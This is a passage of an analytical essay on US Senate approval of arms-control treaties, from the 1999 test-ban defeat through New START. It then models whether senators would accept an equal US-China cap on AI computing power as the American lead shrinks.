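In the spring of 1999 Kyl began asking Republican senators privately how they would vote, avoiding anyone likely to reveal the effort. His staff prepared briefing books, and Schlesinger met with undecided Republicans. By 14 September, according to Kyl, he had the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. By the end of the month he had 42.

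The Democrats did not know this. All 45 had signed a letter in July asking for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to obstruct Senate business until the treaty got a debate. Later that month Democratic leaders planned a non-binding resolution asking for a vote by the end of March 2000. They considered that Lott might call an early vote instead, but thought it unlikely.

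On 29 September Lott offered ten hours of debate and a vote within about a week. The Democrats negotiated for a little more time and on 1 October accepted a maximum of 18 hours of debate and a vote as early as 12 October. Each party's leader could propose only one amendment. By comparison, the Senate had spent 18 days debating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the floor in 1972, after eight days of committee hearings.

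White House officials had advised against accepting Lott's offer. But Democrats had demanded a vote so publicly that they would have looked foolish turning one down, and they feared that if they refused, the treaty would wait until at least the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said that if the treaty had to die, he would rather have "the world knowing who killed you". Some Democrats also hoped that Republicans would be reluctant to cast the deciding vote against a popular treaty.

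Clinton now campaigned hard, but within days senators from both parties were telling him that he would lose. Treaty supporters then tried to postpone the vote. Lott would agree only if Clinton asked for the delay and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise.

The next day, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking to put off the decision until the next Congress. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered not to seek another vote before 2001 unless the international situation changed. Lott seemed ready to agree, but changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators. Kyl, Helms and three others refused.

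On 13 October, the Democrats had one more chance to stop the treaty debate from resuming. The Senate had paused it to pass a farm bill and needed a simple majority to return to it. The motion to return would have failed if five Republicans had joined the Democrats, but none did, and it passed 55 to 45 (U.S. Department of State, *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty*, 1999). The 55 included all 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay and all four who later voted for the treaty.

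The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) gives the final result as 48 for and 51 against.

| | For | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four Republicans in favour were John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who thought the Senate had abdicated its duty by rushing, answered "present". The treaty needed 66 or 67 votes, depending on whether Byrd counted towards the total. It was the first security treaty the Senate had voted down since the Treaty of Versailles.

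### Partisanship or substance

Clinton called the vote partisan politics of the worst kind. Lott answered that it was "not about politics" but about a flawed treaty that nobody could verify.

Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, mostly sides with Clinton. He thinks many Republicans wanted to hurt a president they despised, only months after the Senate acquitted him in his impeachment trial. Lott treated the treaty like a fight over the budget or gun control and pressed his party to stay united. In a June 1999 poll that Kimball cites, 82% of the public and 80% of Republicans supported approval. But Kimball also blames Clinton. Clinton didn't appoint anyone to coordinate the campaign, although he had done so for the enlargement of NATO, and he started lobbying in earnest only after the Senate scheduled the vote.

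Owens agrees that Clinton did too little, and takes this as a sign that the treaty was never very important to Clinton. But Owens argues that it deserved to fail anyway. His best evidence is that moderates such as Olympia Snowe of Maine and Richard Lugar of Indiana voted against it. Lugar had consistently supported arms control agreements, but said that this one fell short of the standard of earlier treaties.

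Both men had taken sides, Kimball as a campaigner for the treaty and Owens as a former official in the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes. The dates and vote counts are more reliable than either man's view of other people's motives.

Kyl had enough votes to block the treaty two weeks before Lott proposed his timetable, so the short debate did not create the blocking minority. By the end of September, 42 senators had committed to vote against the treaty, which left at most 58 votes in favor. The rush may explain some of the nine further votes that opponents gained by 13 October, but the treaty would have failed even without those nine.

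This doesn't prove that substance decided the matter. Kyl's senators made their commitments before any hearings on the treaty, after briefings from one side. No Democrat voted no, though a few probably would have if all 100 senators had judged the evidence on ageing warheads and faint seismic signals independently. Members of the two parties sincerely disagreed about treaties, but that makes it hard to explain the procedural vote, in which two dozen Republicans who had said they wanted a delay voted against one. John Warner of Virginia, who had organised the request for a delay with the Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan, explained that they should never have to challenge their leader.

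Party loyalty therefore best explains why the Senate held the vote instead of leaving the treaty pending, as it usually does. It explains less well why the treaty fell short of the votes it needed. Lugar objected both to the "abrupt and truncated" process and to the treaty itself, and there is no good reason to think only one objection was genuine.

More time might have changed some minds. Two years earlier Clinton had won approval of a ban on chemical weapons by accepting a long list of conditions, and Lott had voted for it. The October agreement did not allow that kind of bargaining. But conditions could not have changed the features that troubled people like Schlesinger, because the Senate could not add an expiry date or permit small tests without asking the other countries to reopen the text, and more than 150 had already signed it. A longer debate would probably have produced a closer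 vote, but reaching 67 would have required winning every uncommitted senator and at least nine of the 42.

### How much of this was Jackson's argument

The test ban easily satisfied the no-inferiority rule, but the fear of hidden tests resembled Jackson's complaints about SALT II. In both cases, critics accepted that the written terms were equal but argued that the rival would still end up ahead. Jackson had also preferred to count what satellites could see, and an underground cavity test with a yield equal to a few tons of TNT was the kind of thing he had not wanted to take on trust.

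Some of the same people were also involved, including Schlesinger and Richard Perle, a former Jackson aide who defended the treaty's opponents in the New York Times. Kyl's method resembled Jackson's in that he secured the support of more than a third of the Senate before the debate began. But the connection was loose. Ernest Hollings, who had supported Jackson's amendment, voted for the test ban.

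The argument about ageing warheads goes beyond anything in the 1972 amendment. It would have applied even if Russia and China had obeyed the treaty perfectly, because it concerned what the United States would be able to do rather than how it compared with a rival. Javits was similarly reluctant to be tied to parity in 1972.

The treaty's supporters were offering an equal rule that they expected to preserve an American lead, something Jackson had never been able to get from Moscow. Fifty of the 54 Republicans who voted opposed the treaty anyway. Many of them doubted that the lead would last without tests. Others probably disliked any permanent limit on American weapons. Biden thought this was the real issue, and said just before the roll call that the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control". That overstated Lugar's position, but it may have been true of Helms. We can't tell from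 the vote how many senators belonged in each group.

### The test ban since 1999

Clinton announced within hours that the United States would continue its moratorium on testing. His secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told foreign governments that the country would still meet its obligations as a signatory, which include not defeating the treaty's purpose. Lott and Helms said the Senate's vote had ended those obligations. Kimball replied that the decision was the president's, as it had been when Carter kept to the terms of SALT II. Later presidents kept the moratorium, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

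The CTBT now has 188 signatures but is still not in force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, a step President Vladimir Putin presented as mirroring the American position. Russia could thus use the Senate's vote, 24 years later, to claim that it was only restoring equality.

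President Donald Trump also appealed to equality. In October 2025 he directed the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosions and others missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

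The order was hard to interpret partly because nobody outside government knew what the other countries were doing. If they were testing only missiles, the United States was already their equal, but if they were secretly carrying out tiny nuclear explosions, an equal basis might mean doing the same. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes experts who warned that full American tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The treaty's supporters had made the same argument in 1999.

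In 2026 the United States accused China and Russia of very low-yield nuclear tests. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that American officials raised the accusation with China in confidential talks in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Arms Control Association considers one suspected Chinese explosion in 2020 possible but not established.

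If the accusation is true, the opponents of 1999 were right that a country could test in secret and leave others arguing about it years later. But it would not prove them right about the consequences, because nobody has shown publicly that China gained an important advantage. Supporters can also say that inspectors could have visited the site if the treaty had been in force. For that to happen, the United States, China and the other countries whose ratification was still needed would all have had to ratify it, although supporters believed in 1999 that China was waiting for the United States to go first.

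By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no steps that year towards an explosive test, though Kimball, who now directs the Arms Control Association, believed that it was still considering one. On 30 September the government set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, said the experiment would improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the blast took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, the technique Owens had warned about.

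The United States and China have also discussed letting each other's experts visit their nuclear weapons laboratories. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that China raised the idea first. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, had proposed letting Russia and China bring radiation detectors to American subcritical experiments if they allowed the same at theirs. Such visits would not limit any country's weapons, so a president could probably agree to them without 67 votes in the Senate.

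## Arms treaties the Senate did approve

SALT II and the comprehensive nuclear test ban both set formally equal terms, and the Senate approved neither. If the demand for equality explains those failures, the treaties that senators did approve should have been more equal. The table lists six of the best-known approved treaties and the party that controlled the Senate at the time of each vote.

| Treaty | Main terms | President who signed | Senate majority | Vote |
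|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | Harding, Republican | Republican | 74–1 (1922) |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Reagan, Republican | Democratic | 93–5 (1988) |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles each | George H. W. Bush, Republican | Democratic | 93–6 (1992) |
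| START II, 1993 | 3,000–3,500 warheads each, no MIRVs on land-based missiles | George H. W. Bush, Republican | Republican | 87–4 (1996) |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads each | George W. Bush, Republican | Republican | 95–0 (2003) |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles each | Obama, Democrat | Democratic | 71–26 (2010) |

All six treaties gave the United States a limit at least as high as its rival's, so they satisfy the no-inferiority rule. But SALT II and the test ban satisfied it too, so equal limits alone can't explain why some treaties passed and others didn't.

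Presidents had also learned not to bring the Senate anything less than equal limits, as Kissinger's advice to Ford before Vladivostok showed. No president since the Interim Agreement of 1972 has asked Congress to accept a lower limit than Moscow's, so nobody knows how senators would vote on a permanent treaty that set one.

### Parity with Britain in 1922

In 1921 the United States could probably have built the strongest navy in the world. It had come out of the First World War much richer than Britain, and it had more large warships under construction. Instead, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap their unfinished ones. Total tonnage would then stay at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States,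 Britain and Japan. The final treaty allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

The United States gave up more unfinished ships in the halt than any other country, but it gave up only a prospective lead, because the Royal Navy was still at least as strong. To overtake it, Congress would have had to keep funding the building programme it had begun in 1916, and many members wanted to stop. William Borah, an Idaho Republican, had already persuaded Congress to ask for talks with Britain and Japan on naval cuts. The treaty's preamble, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims.

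Senators also did not have to accept parity with the country they feared most. The American and Japanese navies each regarded the other as the most likely enemy, and the United States kept a five-to-three advantage over Japan. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60%. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also limit the American fleet and make it less of a threat. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made Japan safer in its own waters than the ratio alone would have.

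President Warren Harding had put the Senate leaders of both parties on the American delegation, and the Senate consented to the naval treaty on 29 March 1922 with one vote against. Five days earlier, it had voted only 67 to 27 for another treaty from the same conference, in which four powers promised to consult each other about disputes in the Pacific. Many senators distrusted anything that looked like an alliance, but hardly any objected to a navy equal to Britain's. The naval treaty vote is good evidence that the Senate can give up a possible lead to save money, but weaker evidence that it would accept parity with the country's main rival.

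### Equal limits, unequal cuts

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set a limit of zero for both countries. The Soviet Union had more of the banned missiles, so it destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. The treaty could therefore satisfy both senators who cared about equal limits and senators who cared about the balance of forces. Ernest Hollings, who had voted against the Interim Agreement in 1972, was the only Democrat among the five senators who voted against the treaty.

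The next two treaties dealt with Jackson's old complaint about heavy missiles. START I cut the Soviet force from 308 to 154. START II would have removed the rest by banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. This history might suggest that the Senate wanted the forces themselves to be equal and approved treaties once they came close to achieving that.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 doesn't fit that idea. It set a range for deployed warheads, let both countries keep the warheads they took out of service, and had no inspections of its own. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) reports that John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate rejected his amendments to strengthen verification by 50 votes to 45, then approved the treaty with no votes against.

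### What New START cost

Seven years later Barack Obama sent the Senate a fairly similar treaty, which it approved with only six votes to spare. New START lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550, from 6,000 under START I and 1,700 to 2,200 under the Moscow Treaty, as Kyodo News' *U.S. Senate ratifies new arms reduction pact with Russia* (2010) reported. The real cut was smaller, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. The treaty also restored inspections, which had lapsed when START I expired in December 2009.

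Obama had 58 Democrats and independents in the Senate and needed nine Republicans if all 100 senators voted. His administration concentrated on Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban and whom Republicans now trusted to negotiate for them. Kyl wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. In May 2010 the administration promised $80 billion over ten years, and in November it added $4.1 billion.

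Much of this was not new money. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* describes the May pledge as an increase of $10 billion, which would bring the total extra cost to about $14 billion. The administration also committed well over $100 billion to modernising missiles and bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward*. Some of that money would probably have been spent anyway, because the existing weapons were getting old.

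On 16 November, after Republicans had gained six Senate seats, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty that year. Obama decided to go ahead without him but kept the funding promises. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and former Republican officials such as James Baker and Brent Scowcroft backed the treaty. The outcome was still uncertain two days before the vote. Then Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, a member of the Republican leadership, announced his support, and Bob Corker and four other Republicans quickly followed.

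Thirteen of the 39 Republicans who voted supported the treaty. Kyl and John McCain voted no, although the Senate had accepted Kyl's amendments on modernisation and McCain's on missile defence. These concessions may still have mattered, because Republicans who were leaning towards the treaty could point to them when explaining a yes vote.

The Senate's resolution of ratification for New START, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), set several conditions. Obama had to certify, and tell Russia, that the United States would keep improving its missile defences. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, he had to seek talks on short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit and in which Russia still had a large lead. He also had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American bombers, submarines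 and land-based missiles. If Congress later provided less money than planned, the president would have 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. None of these conditions changed the treaty's text, and senators rejected every amendment that would have done so.

Michael Enzi of Wyoming complained that equal limits required cuts only from the United States and left Russia room to build up, which was almost the reverse of the INF case. In a non-binding declaration in the resolution, the Senate addressed this worry by asking the president to pace American reductions so that Russia's forces never exceeded American ones by enough to endanger national security. Unlike Jackson's rule, this declaration applied to the weapons each country actually had.

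### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues think a dove, meaning a president who puts less weight on military competition, can make the same kinds of deals with adversaries as a hawk but has to concede more to win the Senate's approval. They call the extra concessions a ratification premium, which usually takes the form of military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict. They therefore consider the common claim that only Nixon, a well-known anti-communist, could have made peace with communist China half right.

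Their mathematical model has three Americans in it: the president, the pivotal senator, and an "endorser", a senator who specialises in defence and whose judgement others follow. Each of them values both spending at home and strength against the rival. The satisfaction of any one of them is

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

where m is the share of American resources that goes to the military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the person cares about the competition. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

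In an invented example, the United States and its rival each spend 25%. A hawk with a g of 1 is content with that level, while a dove with a g of 0.64 would rather spend 15%. A treaty would lower American spending to 21% and the rival's to 9%. If the rival complies, both the hawk and the dove are better off. If the rival cheats and stays at 25%, the hawk is worse off than before, but the dove is still slightly better off because the dove wanted to cut spending anyway.

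The president and the endorser know whether the rival is likely to comply, but the pivotal senator does not. When a hawkish president signs a treaty, the senator can infer that it is safe. A dovish president might sign even an unsafe treaty, so the senator waits for the endorser, who tends to be more hawkish and can ask for something in return for support. Everyone knows the president made a concession to get the endorsement, but the senator can still learn something from the size of that concession, because an endorser would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one.

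Kreps and colleagues then compared two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. They paired Nixon's 1972 agreements with SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty with New START. In both pairs the Republican had little trouble and the Democrat faced expensive demands. Nixon had promised new weapons too, but Kissinger later said the administration was determined to build them anyway. The extra defence spending that Sam Nunn asked for was a real cost to Carter.

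The four cases illustrate the theory but are too few to establish it, and the pairs were not perfectly matched. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators a new reason to distrust it, and New START had its own inspection rules for them to examine. A more serious problem is that a senator who distrusts a dove will behave the same way as one who simply wants to deny the other party a success. The researchers show this in their model and accept that the two motives are hard to tell apart in practice. Jeff Sessions of Alabama, for instance, argued that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would not bargain hard enough with Russia. He may have believed this, but it was also a convenient argument against a Democratic president.

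### Which explanation fits best

The party splits that Kreps and colleagues collected are more informative than the case studies. Each arms control treaty with Moscow that a Republican president signed from 1972 onwards won the votes of at least 88% of the Republican senators and 96% of the Democratic senators who voted.

Treaties that Democratic presidents signed did much worse among Republicans, and the gap grew. In 1963, 76% of Republicans voted for the partial test ban, and 80% later voted for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Lyndon Johnson signed in 1968. Only 7% voted for the comprehensive test ban, and a third voted for New START. The one clear exception is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which passed unanimously.

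The best single explanation is therefore the party of the president who negotiated the treaty, and polarisation made this matter more over time. Democratic senators supported arms control under presidents of either party, so a Republican president could count on most of them and only had to keep his own party together. A Democratic president had to find votes among Republicans, who were more sceptical. Polarisation alone does not explain this pattern, because it would also have led Democrats to oppose the Moscow Treaty in 2003, and none did.

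The Senate approved START II in 1996, when Clinton was president and Republicans controlled the Senate, as they did when the test ban failed three years later. Bush had negotiated START II, and 91% of Republicans voted for it. But it was also a better deal than the test ban by Jackson's standards, so the two votes aren't enough to tell how much of that support was due to Bush.

Side payments explain less, since they may account for New START's narrow margin but not for the 93 or 95 votes that other treaties received with little offered in return. The safeguards Clinton offered in 1999 also won over very few Republicans. Equal limits look more like a condition for the Senate to consider a treaty at all. But the evidence about Democratic presidents is thin, because since the 1970s it consists mainly of SALT II, the test ban and New START.

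### One rival or two

The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). In 2021 they extended the treaty for the five years it allowed. Russia stopped carrying it out in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

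In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

The administration had two objections to the old limits. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that Russia's lead in short-range weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage", the phrase Paul Robinson had used about the test ban in 1999. The other objection was that New START left out China. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that true arms control was impossible without China. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) criticised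 his remarks. The Senate's 2010 resolution had already asked the president to consult senators if another country's nuclear build-up endangered supreme American interests.

The figures below come from *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026). The American and Russian launcher counts date from September 2022, when the two countries last exchanged them, and the Chinese count is partly an estimate.

| | Warheads in stockpile | Deployed missiles and bombers |
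|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 | 659 |
| Russia | about 4,600 | 540 |
| China | more than 600 | about 492 |
| Russia and China together | more than 5,200 | about 1,032 |

The United States has more deployed missiles and bombers than either Russia or China, but far fewer than the two combined. China's arsenal is growing quickly. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and conclude that agreements between Washington and Moscow alone are no longer adequate.

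Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argued against keeping the old ceiling when the United States would probably face two nuclear peers and could not check whether Russia was complying. Amato (2026), in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, recommended about 2,400 deployed warheads, 55% more than New START allowed. Amato based this number on what American strategy requires rather than on the sum of Russian and Chinese forces. Someone can therefore want a larger force because of China without insisting on matching both countries weapon for weapon.

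Opponents argue that if the United States went above the old limits, Russia could do the same and China would have more reason to expand, according to the Arms Control Association's *Does the United States Need More Nuclear Weapons?* Knox's *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (2026) estimates that the United States and Russia could field hundreds of extra weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, had joined a bipartisan commission in warning about two nuclear peers, but she told senators in February that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States if the limits ended. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said in The Moscow Times' *US and Russia shrug as landmark nuclear treaty expires* (2026) that Washington could have kept the limits with Russia for a year while seeking a deal with China.

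A demand to match both rivals would also be very hard to write into a treaty. If the United States must have as many weapons as Russia and China combined, and Russia must have as many as the United States, then China can have none. Jackson's rule avoids this problem because it compares the United States with one country at a time. An equal ceiling for all three countries would satisfy the rule, even though Russia and China together could have twice as many weapons as the United States.

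Lewis proposes a ceiling of that kind, in which each country would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already under it, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite, without inspectors. But the pledge would not limit warheads, so China could keep closing the gap in warheads. China has refused for now to join talks on reductions and says the two largest nuclear powers must cut first. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts each of those two powers' stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads, a higher figure than Lewis's, so China has less reason than they do to accept limits.

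Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. As of December, the United States was not negotiating arms limits with China or Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

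## How a shrinking lead changes the vote on equal limits

None of the best-known arms treaties is a close precedent for an equal limit on compute. The United States was behind in launchers in 1972, and in 1922 it gave up a naval lead it had not yet gained. Under an equal compute cap, it would give up a lead it already has but may be losing. Whether senators would agree to that depends largely on what they expect to happen without a treaty.

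### What the pivotal senator compares

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes treaty-making as a two-level game. The president faces foreign negotiators at one table and legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. Putnam calls the set of agreements a country would ratify its "win-set", and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

The two-thirds rule makes the American win-set smaller than a simple majority would. This can help American negotiators. The Carter administration, for example, warned Panama several times that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But if a win-set gets too small, it no longer overlaps with the other country's and the talks fail.

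When a treaty reaches the floor, senators compare it with having no agreement, not with a better treaty they can imagine. Without an agreement, things often stay as they are, but Putnam points out that they can also get worse. He uses SALT as an example of a negotiation in which people at home mostly wanted the same thing. Nobody complained that a treaty cut Soviet forces too much, but people disagreed about how much to risk a deadlock to get what they wanted.

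The pivotal senator's choice can be written as a simple condition. The senator votes yes if

C + S ≥ E

where C is the value of the American position under the cap, S is the value of any side payments, and E is the expected value of the race without a cap. C includes benefits that both countries would share, such as money saved or a lower risk of disaster. S might have to be larger for a president with a dovish reputation, as Kreps and colleagues argue. When Kissinger asked in 1972 where the United States would be in five years without a freeze, he was asking senators to lower their estimate of E.

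That estimate depends on a forecast:

E = p × D + (1 − p) × H

Here p is the probability that the American lead keeps shrinking, D is the value of the race if it does, and H is its value if the United States holds its lead.

### A lead of four to one

In an invented example, the United States has four times as much compute as China, and the ratio halves every two years. Each country's share of the combined compute is a crude measure of its position.

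| Years after the vote | US to China | American share | Average American share since the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | – |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 74% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 8 | 11% | 43% |

An equal national cap would give the United States a 50% share every year. A senator who expects the decline to continue and looks ten years ahead should prefer the cap, because without it the US share would average only 43% over that period. A senator who expects export controls or new spending to hold the lead at four to one would see the cap only as a loss, since it would cut the US share from 80% to 50%.

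Most senators would be somewhere in between. Over ten years, with no side payments or shared benefits, the cap is worth accepting only if the senator is at least 81% sure that the decline will continue. If side payments and shared benefits together are worth as much as another 10 percentage points, being 54% sure is enough.

Suppose the vote takes place two years later, when the lead is down to two to one. The senator then needs to be only 45% sure of further decline, even without side payments. In this example a shrinking lead makes equal limits easier to approve, so a shrinking lead does not by itself make them harder to approve.

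The result depends on China overtaking the United States. If the American share stopped falling at parity, it would average 56% over the ten years from the first vote, and the cap would still lower that average. A senator who expects the two countries to end up level has no reason to accept parity early, except for the side payments and the shared benefits.

Supporters of a treaty do not have to agree on a forecast. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, namely disarmament, stability and advantage. One senator might vote for a compute cap because she expects the US to lose its lead, and another because a race seems dangerous whoever wins.

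China may be harder to persuade than the Senate. If China also expects to overtake the United States, its win-set gets smaller as the American lead shrinks, even as the American win-set grows. China can expect an average share of 57% over ten years if the United States starts with a four-to-one lead, or 70% if the lead is two-to-one. To accept 50%, it would have to value the shared benefits at 7 points or more in the first case and 20 or more in the second.

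Both governments could still agree if each was pessimistic about its own prospects, or if both badly wanted to avoid a race. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that neither condition seems likely at the moment for nuclear weapons. He argues that leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as harmful enough to worry about, and that nothing comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis has happened to change their minds.

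### Loss aversion and blame

This arithmetic assumes that senators treat a lost lead like any other disadvantage, but people often don't treat losses that way. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and will often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

A compute cap would offer senators that kind of gamble. If a senator is 85% sure that the lead will keep shrinking, the race gives an expected average share of 49% over ten years, compared with 50% under the cap. But the cap makes a drop from 80% certain, while the race leaves a 15% chance of losing nothing. A senator who hates to accept a certain loss might therefore vote against the cap.

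However, whether equal limits feel like a loss depends on the starting point. Jackson's supporters did not see equal ceilings as a loss, because the American lead in launchers had already gone. The certain loss also shrinks with the lead, from 30 points at four to one to 17 points at two to one. Loss aversion should therefore be strongest early on, which is a reason to expect approval to get easier over time. It is also uncertain how far experiments on individuals making simple bets apply to senators who have staff, briefings and months to decide.

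Blame might matter more, because a vote for a cap is on the record, whereas no senator would have voted for a gradual loss of the US lead. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American arms agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it as not worth the concessions. This is one scholar's judgement, but Kissinger acted on a similar one in 1974, when he advised Ford against unequal ceilings even though he considered them militarily harmless.

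The best evidence against this worry is polling that suggests voters like arms control. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports a 2026 YouGov poll in which 91% of Americans, including 89% of Trump voters, supported capping the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. NTI, which campaigns against nuclear dangers, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media. In a February 2019 survey reported by Voice of the People, 82% favoured extending New START. Voice of the People's briefing for a question on the extension explained that the treaty set equal levels for both countries.

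Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84% to 88% of Americans supported arms control talks with Russia and China, but that they knew little about specific agreements. Such support may not last through a campaign against a treaty. Public support for SALT II fell quickly in 1979, and the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 even though it was popular. The polls on New START also concerned two countries with roughly equal arsenals, so they do not show how people would react to giving up a lead.

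### Experiments on relative gains

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) tested a related question, whether Americans mind a trade deal that also helps the other country. They surveyed a national sample in October 2013 and surveyed 2,350 of the same people again that December. They described a trade policy to each person and randomly varied who gained and who lost jobs.

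On average, people cared about American jobs but hardly at all about foreign ones. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. When the United States gained jobs, support did not differ significantly by whether the trading partner gained or lost them (averages of 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale).

The average did not show that two groups reacted in opposite ways. People who scored above the median on social dominance, a measure of how strongly someone prefers hierarchy to equality between groups, supported the policy more when the partner lost jobs. So did the half of the sample who had said before the experiment that trade helps one country at the other's expense. Republicans supported the policy more than Democrats did when only the United States gained, but less when both countries gained.

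This party difference matters because a Democratic president would need Republican votes for a treaty. Another finding was that people thought the United States had gained less from a policy when its partner gained too, even though the policy created the same number of American jobs. Senators or voters might similarly undervalue the reduction in risk from a cap because China would benefit too.

Yeung and Quek (2022) ran their experiment during the US-China trade war and found that relative gains shaped opinion when both countries were gaining. This suggests that voters may care more about which country gains more than the 2013 averages imply, though it does not necessarily contradict Mutz and Kim, who compared a partner that gained with one that lost.

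*Fair Share?* (Brutger and Rathbun, 2021) found that Americans consider a trade deal much more unfair when it leaves their own country behind than when it leaves the other country behind, a pattern it calls "asymmetric fairness". Jackson's no-inferiority rule had the same asymmetry. An equal cap on AI computing power would seem fair to Americans who judged the limits themselves, but it might seem unfair to those who judged the change from today, because only the United States would have to give up a lead.

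All three experiments concern trade, where each country can gain jobs without making the other less safe. Relative gains should matter more in an arms agreement, because a rival can use its gains against you. But nobody in these experiments had to weigh a possible disaster against a smaller lead. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on attitudes to AI, described an experiment with messages about a US–China arms race and concluded that warnings about the race need to explain the policy trade-offs. The report also suggested that news stories about China catching up could have shaped Americans' perceptions. Such impressions may influence a senator's estimate of p as much as chip counts do.

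### Elections and industry

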